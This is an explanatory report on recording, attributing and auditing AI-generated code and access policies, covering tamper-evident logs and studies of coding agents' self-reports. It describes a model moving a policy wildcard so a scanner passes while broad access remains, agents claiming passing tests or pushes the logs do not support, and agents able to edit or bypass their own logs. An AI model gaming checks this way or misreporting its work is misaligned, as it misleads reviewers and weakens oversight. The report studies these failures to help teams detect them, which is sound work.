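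Errors can also enter when someone translates the intent into a form a solver can use. In AutoCedar's running example, members of a band may download the tracks of their new album. If the translation gives each user a role called "band member", a member of any band can download the tracks. A policy built on that translation passes every later check, because the checks use the same mistaken definition.

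Many tools also analyse only one policy at a time. In the Photo example, a tool that analyses only the policy on Photo reports that Ace has no access, because that policy names only Ace's account. But AWS allows the request when the policy on Ace is also in force. Barnett and colleagues show that no simple combination of the separate results gives the right answer in all cases, and they built a tool that models how permissions pass from an account to its roles. A record should therefore list the other policies included in the comparison.

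The choice of tool also depends on the cloud provider and the kind of file. *CloudSec* (2023) notes that Zelkova is not open source and can't be extended to other policy languages, while the open-source tool Quacky handles policies for AWS and Microsoft's Azure. In 2025 AWS released open-source analysis tools for Cedar, described in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*. For network rules, *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes et al.) presents Tiros, a tool that applies similar reasoning to virtual networks.

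### A record for the wildcard rule

As with any AI-generated change, the record for a policy needs the request, the model version and an owner. The table lists the additional entries for the invoice service, first for the wildcard rule and then for a corrected rule that allows one action on one folder (the details are invented).

| Entry | Wildcard rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | The invoice service may read files in the billing folder until 31 March 2027. It needs no other access. | The same |
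| Computed access difference | 120 permissions added, 119 of them unintended; none removed | 1 permission added, none unintended; none removed |
| Request that must succeed | Read a file in the billing folder: allowed | Allowed |
| Request that must fail | Read a file in the payroll folder: allowed, so the check fails | Denied, so the check passes |
| Dry-run output | 1 policy to create, 0 to change, 0 to delete | The same |
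| Expiry date | None | 31 March 2027; the billing team gets a reminder two weeks earlier |
| Rollback step | Delete the policy | Delete the policy |

The request that must succeed gives the same result under both rules, so it can't reveal the unintended permissions. The request that must fail can reveal only one of the 119. A rule that allowed all three actions on the billing folder alone would pass both tests but still grant two unintended permissions. The computed difference covers every case. The two requests are still useful because they run against the real system, where other policies also apply, and because a billing manager can understand them without reading the policy.

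A model can draft test requests for a policy. *CloudFix* (2025) uses 45 faulty AWS policies from users who had asked for help, each with a description of what the user wanted and a corrected version from an AWS engineer. For ten of them, the researchers had a model turn the description into test requests, which guided an automatic repair. If the same agent writes the policy and the requests, one misunderstanding can affect both, so the person who wanted the access should confirm the requests.

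A dry run calculates what a tool would create, change or delete, without doing it. For infrastructure definitions this can be the most important entry, because it can reveal that a harmless-looking edit will delete a database and create an empty one in its place. It is much less useful for access policies. The dry run in the table correctly shows one new policy under both rules, so it doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart.

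Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, found real cases of this weakness. They asked three models, all now old, to repair Terraform files so that a security scanner would stop reporting a particular problem. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removed the targeted warning in 80 of 96 repairs. The researchers could compare dry runs from before and after repair for 14 files from real projects, and human annotators judged that the original flaw remained in 10 of them. Nine of the 10 involved the same scanner rule, which checks for a wildcard in an access policy. The model had moved the wildcard to a place the rule didn't check, so the scanner and the dry run both passed while the broad access stayed in force.

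The other two models left the flaw in 9 and 8 of 14 files. None of the models did so in 23 files where the researchers had inserted a defect, nor did Gemini in 31 more comparisons that the researchers made possible by supplying missing set-up. The study can't establish how common the failure is, because it found so few cases and most of them involved one scanner rule. But it shows that a clean scan and a successful dry run are not enough to approve an access policy.

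An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed mistake can do harm. It can also cause an outage if the service still needs the access then, so the record should name someone to remind beforehand. Rollback is easy here because the service had no access before. To undo a change to an existing policy, the team needs the exact previous version. Restoring the old rules doesn't undo the exposure of a file someone has already read, and restoring a deleted database's definition doesn't recover its data. The record should list these irreversible effects before anyone approves the change.

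### How often models get it wrong

AutoCedar's evaluation provides the best recent figures for access policies. Vatsa and colleagues gave 200 written requirements, and the vocabulary that the policy had to use, to the model GPT-6-Luna and compared its policies with reference solutions. When the model wrote the policy directly, 132 of the 200 policies (66.0%) allowed exactly the right requests. With AutoCedar's approved limits and solver feedback, 178 (89.0%) did. Of the remaining 22 cases, three runs never finished and 19 produced a policy that passed all its checks but was wrong.

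In all 19, the limits were wrong. In 16 the floor required access that the reference solution denied, in two the ceiling excluded access that it allowed, and in one both happened. The solver had enforced limits that misstated the intent. The requirements in this test were also clearer than most real ones, because a model had written them from structured specifications. On requests drawn from three real requirements documents, direct generation did worse. Its policies could express 253 of 316 requests and decided only 109 of those correctly, compared with 268 of 270 for AutoCedar.

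Models also have difficulty reading policies, which matters if a reviewer asks a model to explain a change. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had models describe 587 AWS policies in words and then rebuild each policy from their own description. Models without a reasoning mode produced an equivalent policy in 15.4% to 45.8% of cases. Most reasoning models did so in 86.4% to 93.7% of cases, but one did so in only 36.0%. The reasoning models correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a particular request 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones. Still, the descriptions stayed consistent even when the rebuilt policies were wrong, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of what a policy allows.

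*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compares AI-generated infrastructure code with human-written code, a comparison missing from earlier studies. Shaw ran three security scanners on 1,196 files from 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and on 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the generated ones had about 3.5 times as many scanner findings per resource. The ratio was between 3.2 and 3.9 for all 12 configurations, so switching to another of these models would have made little difference.

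Part of this gap arises because 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server open to the internet. Without those prompts, the configurations still had 2.4 to 4.2 times the human level, depending on how the prompts were classified. About half of the scanner findings with a severity rating were low or informational, so a finding doesn't necessarily give an attacker a way in. Many of the files also wouldn't have worked as written, since only 27% to 35% of those from the leading models met the provider's formal requirements.

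The gap was largest in the smallest files, at 4.9 times the human level for files with a single resource. In files with 20 or more resources it was 1.4 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Shaw concludes that short files, which reviewers tend to approve with little scrutiny, carry the greatest relative risk. That is plausible and consistent with the one-line wildcard rule, but the exact figure is doubtful because, as Shaw warns, his software undercounts the resources in two of the four file formats. This makes generated files in those formats look smaller and worse than they are.

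### What happens when reviewers see the computed access

Vatsa and colleagues also ran a test with human reviewers. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, computes the set of resources a policy allows, or the difference between two policies, and expresses it as a text pattern. Because the exact pattern can be thousands of characters long, a language model proposes a shorter one. The tool then measures how much the two patterns overlap and discards the shorter one if the overlap is below a threshold the user sets.

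The 41 participants were graduate students and current or former software engineers. In one task, they had to work out everything a policy allowed, where several narrow rules distracted from one broad wildcard. In the other, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access. They did each task first with the raw policy files and then with the tool's summary.

| What participants had to do | Right with the raw files | Right with the summary |
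|---|---|---|
| List all the resources that the policy allows | 61.0% | 100% |
| Give an example of access outside the expected area | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Identify which access the change added (none) | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| Identify which access the change removed (none) | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The improvement in the second row could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. Everyone saw the summary after the raw files, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimated that with practice alone, 28 to 33 of the 41 participants would have answered each of the other three questions correctly, whereas 38 to 41 did. As accuracy improved, average confidence in the comparison task also rose, from 2.81 to 4.00 out of 5.

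The comparison task measured false alarms, since the correct answer was that nothing had changed. In the hidden wildcard task, which is closer to the invoice example, almost four in ten participants failed to describe the full access from the raw file. In both tasks the summary more or less contained the answer. Participants did not have to decide whether the access matched what somebody had asked for, and the researchers did not present the policies as AI-generated.

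In AutoCedar's evaluation, 14 people compared its policies with directly generated ones without knowing which was which. They preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers, but they were judging which policy handles a request better, which doesn't measure how many errors they would catch in review. No one appears to have tested whether reviewers make better decisions about AI-generated policies when they have a record like the one for the invoice service. It is therefore unknown whether stated intent, sample requests, dry runs, expiry dates or rollback steps help, or whether reviewers would notice a mistake in the stated intent.

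## How are the records captured, tied to the code and protected from alteration?

The sample records for the session timeout and the invoice service depend on a person or tool writing down the details during the work. Teams usually do this with a commit message trailer, a pull request disclosure, a file that attributes each line, or a saved copy of the session.

| Method | What it covers | Mixed human and AI editing | After the team combines commits at merge |
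|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer | One commit | One statement for the whole commit | May disappear, or apply to the whole combined commit |
| Pull request disclosure | One pull request | One label, or whatever the submitter writes | Stays on the hosting platform, outside the repository |
| Line-by-line attribution | Ranges of lines in each file | Separates lines, with a rule for lines that both edited | Lost unless a tool rewrites it for the new commit |
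| Session capture | The whole session | Shows the order of the agent's work and the person's requests | The transcript survives, but its link to the code may break |

### Capturing who wrote what

A trailer takes almost no effort to add, and the Linux kernel's attribution rule relies on one. But if an agent writes forty lines and a person rewrites ten of them before committing, the trailer can't show which ten. A missing trailer also doesn't prove that no AI was used. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a large study of AI-written code, could identify such code only where a tool had left an explicit mark in the commit's metadata. In a project to measure AI authorship, Jarmak put the trailer-marked share at 14.5%. She treats this as a minimum because a follow-up study could not estimate how much agent-written code carried no trailer.

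A pull request disclosure is coarser still, since one request may combine human-written structure, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs.

Line-by-line attribution is more precise. The Agent Trace format, which the coding-tool maker Cursor proposed and Cognition supports, labels ranges of lines in each file as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can also record the model and a link to the conversation. The line numbers refer to one saved version of the file. To find out who wrote the current line 50, a tool uses the version-control system to find the commit that last changed that line, then looks up the trace for that commit. A range can also carry a hash of its text, so that a tool can identify the code after someone moves it. The format dates from January 2026 and is still a request for comments. It does not specify where to store the traces or what to do when a team combines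 or rewrites commits.

Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, installs hooks, small programs that the agent's software runs before and after each action. After every edit, the hook compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. If a person edits the files between two agent runs, the tool records the lines they changed as human. When someone commits, Git AI gathers these marks into a Git note, a text that Git stores beside a commit without changing the commit or its hash.

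*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarity rule to attribute lines that an agent wrote and a person then changed. The tool compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a machine-translation score based on how many runs of one to four words two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, the block is still attributed to the agent. This prevents a formatting change from turning AI code into human code, but similarity is a poor measure of a change's importance. Replacing a single number in a block of 50 words leaves the score at about 0.95, so if a person changed a timeout from 15 minutes to 150, the tool would still credit the agent with the block.

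In a survey of 24 people, most of them early in their careers, more than 83% agreed with the tool's attribution in four out of five scenarios. They judged screenshots and did not use the tool. They also found a choice between human and agent too simple, and asked for layers of authorship.

The same tool links each line to a group of prompts, because the prompt that triggers an edit is often as short as "Go with the first option". For two of the three agents it supports, the group includes up to five earlier prompts that changed no files, all from the same session, so a constraint the developer stated six prompts earlier would be missing.

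Entire makes a tool that saves the whole session. When someone commits, the tool stores the session log on a separate branch of the repository and adds an identifier to the commit message as a trailer. According to Scarlett (2026), each saved checkpoint contains the state of the code, the transcript, the developer's prompts and line-level attribution.

A transcript can preserve mistakes that never reach a commit. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) analysed a 21,000-line program that Claude models wrote in full over 25 sessions and 210 commits. In 14.3% of code-generation events, the code contained a real error that the tests caught before any commit, so the commit history shows none of these errors.

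All the automatic methods depend on the tool detecting the agent's edits. Git AI's *Changelog* lists three coding products that renamed or added editing tools, and each time Git AI silently stopped tracking some AI edits until it was updated. Tracybot labels every line as human unless it recorded an agent writing it, so any AI edits it misses appear as human work. The "unknown" category in Agent Trace is a safer default.

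### What a merge can erase

Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines all its commits into one new commit. Others rebase it, which replays each commit on top of the latest main code. Both methods produce commits with new hashes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) followed 2,794 merged pull requests from coding agents. Of these, 2,575 (92%) were squashed or rebased, and 219 were merged with their original commits intact.

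Suppose a Git note on commit 7c1e0b4 records that the agent wrote both lines of the timeout change. A squash merge puts those lines into the main code under a different hash, but the note stays on the original commit, which is no longer part of the main history. Git AI examines the final code and copies the attribution into a new note. When someone uses the merge button on GitHub, however, the squash happens on GitHub's servers and not on a developer's computer, so the team has to add a step to its automated checks or use Git AI's version for teams to keep the attribution. The tool does not yet follow files renamed with Git's own command or rewrites of a repository's whole history. Problems have also occurred with operations it does support. Several teams found that squash merges, rebases or contributions from copies of the repository had dropped notes or attached them to the wrong work.

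Squashing several commits into one preserves contributors' names better than the details of what each person contributed. GitHub can list every contributor as a co-author of the combined commit, which led a participant in an Eclipse Foundation discussion to ask how anyone could then tell who wrote what.

Keeping every commit would preserve more of the history, though not necessarily the real sequence of events. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) points out that an agent can create commits whose timestamps, messages and diffs look realistic but do not reflect genuine human development. Jarmak advises teams to test whether their provenance records survive rebases, squash merges, moved files, copied patches and partial adoption of generated work.

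### Tying an approval to one version

Suppose the reviewer of the timeout change approves commit 7c1e0b4 and asks in a comment for a clearer setting name. The agent pushes a second commit that renames the setting and also, by mistake, changes the timeout from 15 to 5. An approval record that gives only the reviewer's name seems to cover the new version too. If the record names 7c1e0b4, anyone can see that the approval doesn't cover the latest commit.

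At its highest level, SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry specification for protecting software on its way from author to user, requires reviewers to review and approve the final version of the code, including any changes made during the review. GitHub has an optional setting that cancels earlier approvals when someone pushes new code.

A squash merge complicates this because it puts a new commit into the main code, with a hash that no reviewer saw. Git also computes a hash of all the files together, ignoring author, date and history. If the main code hasn't changed since the agent started work, this hash is the same for the squashed commit and the approved one, which shows that their contents match. SLSA records can include it beside the commit's own hash. If the main code has changed, the merged files are a combination that the reviewer didn't see, so the record should name both versions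 and include a test run on the merged files.

An approval also applies only where it was given. SLSA requires a new review when reviewed code moves to another repository or branch, with exceptions for well-understood automatic merges. Security policies likewise need a new review when they move to another account. For example, a reviewer who approves the invoice service's rule in a test account with invented bills has not approved it for the account that holds the real ones.

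*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to actions that an agent takes directly. In a hypothetical example, a firm requires a person to approve every email attachment before an agent sends it outside the firm. For one email, a server that the agent doesn't control recorded that the user approved the recipient and the file's hash. For another, the agent's own log shows only that someone clicked to confirm in the chat window. If the server's log is complete, the second email broke the rule, because nobody approved sending that file to that recipient. By the same reasoning, a click that lets a coding agent run a command should not count as approval of the resulting commit.

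### How a hash chain exposes a change

Audit logs use the same kind of hash that identifies a commit. A common choice is SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash from an input of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash stored beside a log entry offers little protection by itself, because anyone who changes the entry can also replace the hash. A hash chain makes this harder by computing each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. The table shows three entries from the timeout session, with invented and shortened hashes.

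| Entry | Text | Input to the hash | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent changed the timeout from 30 to 15 | Start value and entry 1 | a41c |
| 2 | Upload test failed | a41c and entry 2 | 7e09 |
| 3 | Agent shortened the upload from 20 to 10 | 7e09 and entry 3 | c5d2 |

Suppose someone changes "failed" to "passed" in entry 2. The hash of a41c and the altered text is 19bf, not the stored 7e09. If they replace 7e09 with 19bf, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because hashing 19bf with entry 3 does not give c5d2. To hide the change, they have to recompute every hash to the end of the log, which gives a different last hash, say 60aa. The altered chain is then consistent, so an auditor can detect the change only with a copy of c5d2 kept somewhere the culprit could not reach.

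Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes entry 3, the chain ends at 7e09 and every remaining hash is still correct, so the log looks complete even though the record of the edit to the test is missing. Again, a reviewer can detect the deletion only with an outside copy of c5d2.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that chains its entries in this way, numbers them, and lets operators export the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. Where that storage should be depends on who needs to trust the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log that the operator controls may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator. Some systems write the hash to a blockchain for this reason. A timestamping service or a public log at another organisation can provide similar protection and is usually simpler.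 In every case, entries made since the last export remain exposed, so a team that exports its hash once a day could have up to a day's entries altered undetected.

A digital signature shows whose key was used to sign a record. The signer computes it from the record's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record has not changed since. agentdiff, a tool similar to Git AI, signs each of its attribution records. Signatures are reliable only if the private key is protected. If the key is on the computer where the agent runs commands, the agent may be able to give an altered record a valid signature.

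### Proving that one entry is present

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, is left. With 1,024 entries, the first round leaves 512 hashes, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves the root.

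To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and ten hashes. The first is the hash of entry 1. The auditor combines it with the hash of entry 2 to get the hash for the pair. The next hash covers entries 3 and 4, the one after that covers entries 5 to 8, and the tenth covers entries 513 to 1,024. After combining all ten in order, the auditor should get the root that the operator published earlier. If even one letter of the entry has been changed, the result will not match that root.

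A proof made of ten SHA-256 hashes takes up 320 bytes, and doubling the size of the log adds only one more hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which the proof for a log of 80 million events took up 3 kilobytes. The operator can prove that one entry is in the log without showing the auditor the other entries, which matters when those contain another customer's data. A related proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, has used both kinds of proof on a very large scale.

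### Signed statements about source and builds

An attestation is a signed statement about a particular version of a file or program, identified by its hash. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), in-toto, a framework for securing the steps between source code and finished software, pioneered the signed envelope that SLSA later adopted. SLSA 1.2, the current version, restored requirements for source code, which version 1.0 had dropped. SLSA's *Build* track covers the next step, turning source code into a program that people can run.

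| Level | Source | Build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team uses version control | A provenance document shows how the package came about |
| 2 | The platform preserves the history and issues provenance for each version | A hosted build service signs the provenance |
| 3 | The platform enforces the organisation's own rules without a break | The build service also resists tampering during the build |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | No such level |

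With both kinds of attestation, an investigator can start from the program customers are running, find the commit it was built from and check whether that commit was approved. This confirms which version went through which process, but not whether anyone should have shortened the upload test.

SLSA level 4 requires two trusted people, defined as humans, for each change, either an uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. A developer who submits an AI agent's work under their own name therefore needs only one reviewer, while the same code submitted from the agent's own account needs two. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside libraries, as long as no one can influence its identity or code single-handedly. This exemption suits a fixed script better than a coding agent, whose behaviour depends on what one developer types.

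Detailed source provenance has no common format yet, because SLSA leaves each hosting platform to define its own. Agent sessions are a further difficulty. NovaFabric packages and signs a complete session, but argues that existing frameworks assume a sequence of steps, whereas an agent's work can branch and vary from run to run.

### What an intact log can't prove

Hashes and signatures protect whatever someone recorded, including mistakes. If the agent wrongly stated in its description of the timeout change that 20-minute uploads still work, a signature would preserve the false claim and show which key signed it.

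An action that was never recorded leaves no gap in the log. If the failed test had never been logged, the edit to the test would directly follow the edit to the timeout, with consecutive numbers and correct hashes.

Zhao proves that signing cannot fix this. The proof compares two possible histories of the same agent. In one, the agent takes two actions, both with a person's approval. In the other, it also takes a third action without approval and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical, so any rule that relies on them alone must give the same result for both. The statement "a person approved every action" is true only in the first history, so the rule can't safely confirm it. If the approval records are complete, however, a single recorded action without an approval is enough to refute the statement.

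An experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, fits this argument. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's surrounding software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Designs differ on whether they promise a complete record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which uses a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* (2026) holds that an auditor can verify both completeness and integrity without trusting the operator. That claim is defensible for requests that pass through the component that checks and logs them, but an agent with another way to act, such as a second set of cloud credentials, could still act without leaving a record.

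### Why the agent shouldn't write its own log

The execution log is useful because the surrounding software writes it rather than the agent, but it is less useful if the agent can edit it afterwards. An agent with permission to run any command could delete a log while tidying up a folder, or while following a hostile instruction hidden in a web page. Git AI keeps its marks in a folder inside the repository until someone commits, and Entire by default stores sessions on a branch of the same repository. An agent that can run Git commands there may be able to change both. These records are suitable for tracking ordinary work, but they are weak evidence against an agent that has misbehaved.

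aiAuthZ moves the log to a separate machine and keeps both the keys and the access rules out of the agent's environment. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every type of important action. Software teams often have several already: the hosting platform logs each push, the automated check system logs the tests it runs, and the cloud provider logs changes to access policies. An investigator can compare the agent's log with these records in both directions. Every push should have an entry in the agent's log, and every push in the agent's log should appear in the platform's.

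For the timeout change, this comparison would confirm the push and the final passing tests but would not reveal the failed test, which ran only in the agent's session. To record such failures independently, the team would have to make the agent run its tests through a service that keeps its own log.

### Secrets and storage

Software should remove passwords and access keys before it writes a transcript to permanent storage, because any that remain will appear in every later copy. Entire searches for strings that look random and for known patterns, including those of private keys, login tokens and database addresses with embedded passwords. These searches can miss a password like "billing2026" because it looks too ordinary. They can also remove a harmless commit hash because it looks random, which would break the link between transcript and code. If a working key gets into a transcript, the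 team has to cancel the key as well as delete the text.

Entire lets teams keep sessions in the code repository, in a separate private repository or only on the developer's computer. The default is the code repository, which is convenient for reviewers but lets everyone who can copy the code read the transcripts. Sessions kept only on a laptop are private, but the laptop may be gone when an investigator needs them. Git AI, which keeps its records in Git notes, lost some of them in repositories with about 1,000 new commits an hour because so many developers were updating the notes at once. It now offers a separate database.

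*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured the agent's actual decisions, although keeping only a summary would reduce both the volume and the risk. Jarmak recommends preserving the original events where that is lawful and safe, in a log that writers can only add to, and recording who reads it. She found no evidence to justify any particular retention period, so apart from legal duties, teams have to weigh the likely value of an old transcript against the harm if it leaks.

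### Deleting data without breaking the proof

A team may have to delete part of a log, for instance because the agent printed a customer's address while debugging. In a simple hash chain, verification recomputes each entry's hash from its full text, so deleting the address makes the log fail verification just as tampering would.

The usual solution is to store the sensitive text separately and put only its hash in the chain. aiAuthZ encrypts the text, and its chain covers hashes of the text along with the decisions. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain as a new event. An auditor can still verify that the entry existed, its position in the chain and what the system decided, but can no longer read the text. The chain can help settle a dispute about what the text contained only if someone has kept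 a copy to compare with the hash.

The remaining hash can also reveal short or predictable data. Someone who suspects that an entry contained a phone number can hash every possible number and look for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and destroy that value along with the text.

Git history is harder to clean, because every commit's hash depends on the commits before it. Removing an address from an old commit changes the hash of every later commit, so approvals, notes and attestations that name the old hashes no longer match any commit in the main history. SLSA permits such removals only for legal or privacy reasons. The organisation must document its process, and SLSA recommends logging each removal and requiring an administrator and a second trusted person to trigger it. Copies may still remain in backups and on developers'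 computers. It is therefore safer to keep transcripts outside the code's history, in a store that allows deletion, and to attach only a link and a hash to the commit.

Deleting the transcript doesn't delete any summary, cache or search index that software made from it. Jarmak recommends recording which original events each of these came from, so the team can find the ones that contain the address and rebuild them without it.

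## How accurately do coding agents describe their own work?

Even when a team keeps every log, reviewers mostly read the agent's summary, because it is short and arrives with the change. The summary can be wrong or omit something the reviewer needs to know. Researchers have measured both problems, but the headline figures need careful reading.

### How much a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final messages with the logs of what the agents had done. They used SWE-chat, a public corpus of 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents in their own repositories. The corpus covers 205 repositories and 355,942 tool calls. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

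A language model first split each final message into separate claims. If a claim named a file or command, software matched it to the first log entry with the same name. A model dealt with the claims that this rule could not place. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by at least one claim ÷ all actions in the log)

If an agent takes 22 actions and its report mentions 2 of them, the omission rate is 1 − 2/22, or 0.91. The average over 5,115 sessions was also 0.91, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

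The method almost guarantees a high omission score because each claim can match only one action. "I updated all twelve handlers", for example, counts as reporting a single edit. The median report contained four claims and the median session had 59 actions. With those numbers, the omission score is at least 0.93, however well the agent chooses its claims.

The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the session must have contained, such as reading files or running commands. They scored each list from 0 to 1, counting both missed and wrongly included actions, and the average was 0.20. Short reports limit this score too, because the researchers told the model not to list actions merely because a competent agent would probably have taken them.

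Any useful summary leaves out most file reads, so a high omission score is not a sign of deceit. It is also a weak indicator of whether the work was sound, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines.

Counting actions also gives a file read the same weight as a deletion. Of the logged actions, 1,148 (0.3%) looked hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a whole folder or overwriting a repository's shared history. If the session with 22 actions included one such deletion, a report that mentioned only the deletion and one edit would score 0.91, the same as a report that mentioned only two file reads.

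A low omission score can be just as misleading. The agent's description of the session timeout change covers three of the five entries in its log, so its omission score is only 0.4, but one of the two missing entries is the failed test.

### Reports that drift back towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether an agent's report describes what it did or what it had said it would do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as read, write and run. They then looked for the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, allowing other steps in between.

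Divergence is the share of planned steps that fall outside the series of steps common to the plan and the log. The second measure, which the researchers call repair, is the share of the report's steps that match the plan minus the share that match the log. It is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the logged work.

In the timeout example, the plan is read, write, run, and the log is read, write, run, write, run. The log contains the whole plan in order, so divergence is 0, although the agent also made an edit it had not planned. The report is write, write, run. Two of its three steps fit the plan and all three fit the log, so the repair score is 2/3 − 1, or −0.33, which means that by this measure the report is closer to the work than to the plan.

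The median repair score across 2,327 sessions was 0, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But the score rose with divergence from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55), and where agents had diverged most, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log.

Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, every series of steps that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so repair can't be above zero. The maximum possible repair rises as divergence grows. Some correlation would therefore appear even if agents wrote their reports without regard to the plan, and the researchers' adjustment for sequence length doesn't remove it.

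The repair score was positive in 38.7% of sessions. A positive score is worrying when an agent plans to edit a file and run the tests, makes the edit, never runs the tests, and reports doing both. That agent would score 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. But an agent that completed every step and reported them in the planned order rather than the actual order could also get a positive score, so readers can't tell from the score how often agents report steps they skipped.

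Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average, and developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when an agent had departed further from its plan. Such departures are not a warning sign in themselves, since an agent often has good reason to change its plan once it has read the code.

### Why this study has no rate of false claims

The researchers had also hoped to measure what share of claims the log did not support. Using a model to match claims to actions, they got a figure of 35.3%. To check it, they coded 99 of the model-labeled claims by hand without seeing the model's labels.

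| | Model found support | Model found no support |
|---|---|---|
| **Human found support** | 29 | 7 |
| **Human found no support** | 37 | 26 |

The human and the model disagreed on 44 of the 99 claims, and in 37 of those the model had credited the agent with something the human could not find in the log. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, was only 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore published the 35.3% figure but drew no conclusions from it. The hand-coded result can't replace it, because the sample contained only claims that the matching rule could not place and was chosen to include each of the model's verdicts.

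One agent reported that all tests passed, but the only commands in its log were text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a status check. A third said it had created a pull request after only inspecting an automated check and reading some files. Reports also gave totals, such as 62 new tests, that could not be confirmed from the logs.

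An unsupported claim can still be true. The tests might well pass, and the developer might have pushed the changes by hand. The log shows that the agent had no basis in that session for making the claim.

### Descriptions that don't match the diff

A reviewer without a session log can still compare the description with the diff. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues did this automatically for 23,247 closed pull requests from five coding agents. The pull requests come from the AIDev dataset, which according to Leith ends on 1 August 2025, so the agents are well over a year old.

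The detector doesn't interpret the code. It scores from 0 to 1 whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code, whether the types of file it mentions really changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task:

score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The detector flags any description that scores below 0.61. A description that mentions new tests when no test file changed would score 0.6 if it got 0 for file types and full marks for the rest, so the detector would flag it. The description of the timeout change would probably pass, because it mentions a setting and a test and both files changed, and the detector can't check whether "updated" means "weakened".

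The detector flagged 406 requests, the 1.7% mentioned earlier. Two of the researchers had labelled 600 requests by hand. On these, 74% of the detector's flags were correct, but it found only 55% of the seriously inconsistent descriptions. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample and the researchers also used them to choose the threshold. The 1.7% and 2.4% figures both leave out descriptions that were only partly wrong.

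The researchers then sorted 432 descriptions they had judged at least partly inconsistent. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes that were missing from the code. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% were placeholders or incomplete. These shares describe the annotated cases, not agents' mistakes in general. Many of the cases came from the detector, which finds missing changes more easily than subtler errors because it gives the most weight to files that a description mentions but the agent didn't touch.

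### Do reviewers reject inconsistent descriptions?

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. The breakdown by agent makes this gap weaker evidence that reviewers penalise bad descriptions than it first appears.

| Agent | Flagged requests | Merged: flagged | Merged: others | Mean hours to merge: flagged | Mean hours to merge: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% | 24.0 | 70.2 |
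| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% | 38.6 | 5.7 |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% | 14.4 | 21.8 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% | 6.1 | 31.4 |
| All | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% | 55.8 | 16.0 |

More than half of the flagged requests came from GitHub Copilot. Maintainers merged even its unflagged requests less often than those of most other agents. If each agent's flagged requests had been merged as often as its other requests, maintainers would have merged about 69% of all flagged requests. The mix of agents accounts for about 11 points of the 52-point gap in merge rates. Most of the rest is due to Copilot's flagged requests, of which maintainers merged only 8 out of 234. Without Copilot, maintainers merged about 62% of flagged requests and 82% of the others.

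Some of those Copilot requests may never have been finished. In 74% of Copilot's annotated cases, the description claimed changes that were missing, as one would expect if the agent opened a request, described the work it intended to do and then stopped. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Closing an empty request is routine cleanup, so we can't infer from it whether a misleading description made the maintainer trust the agent less.

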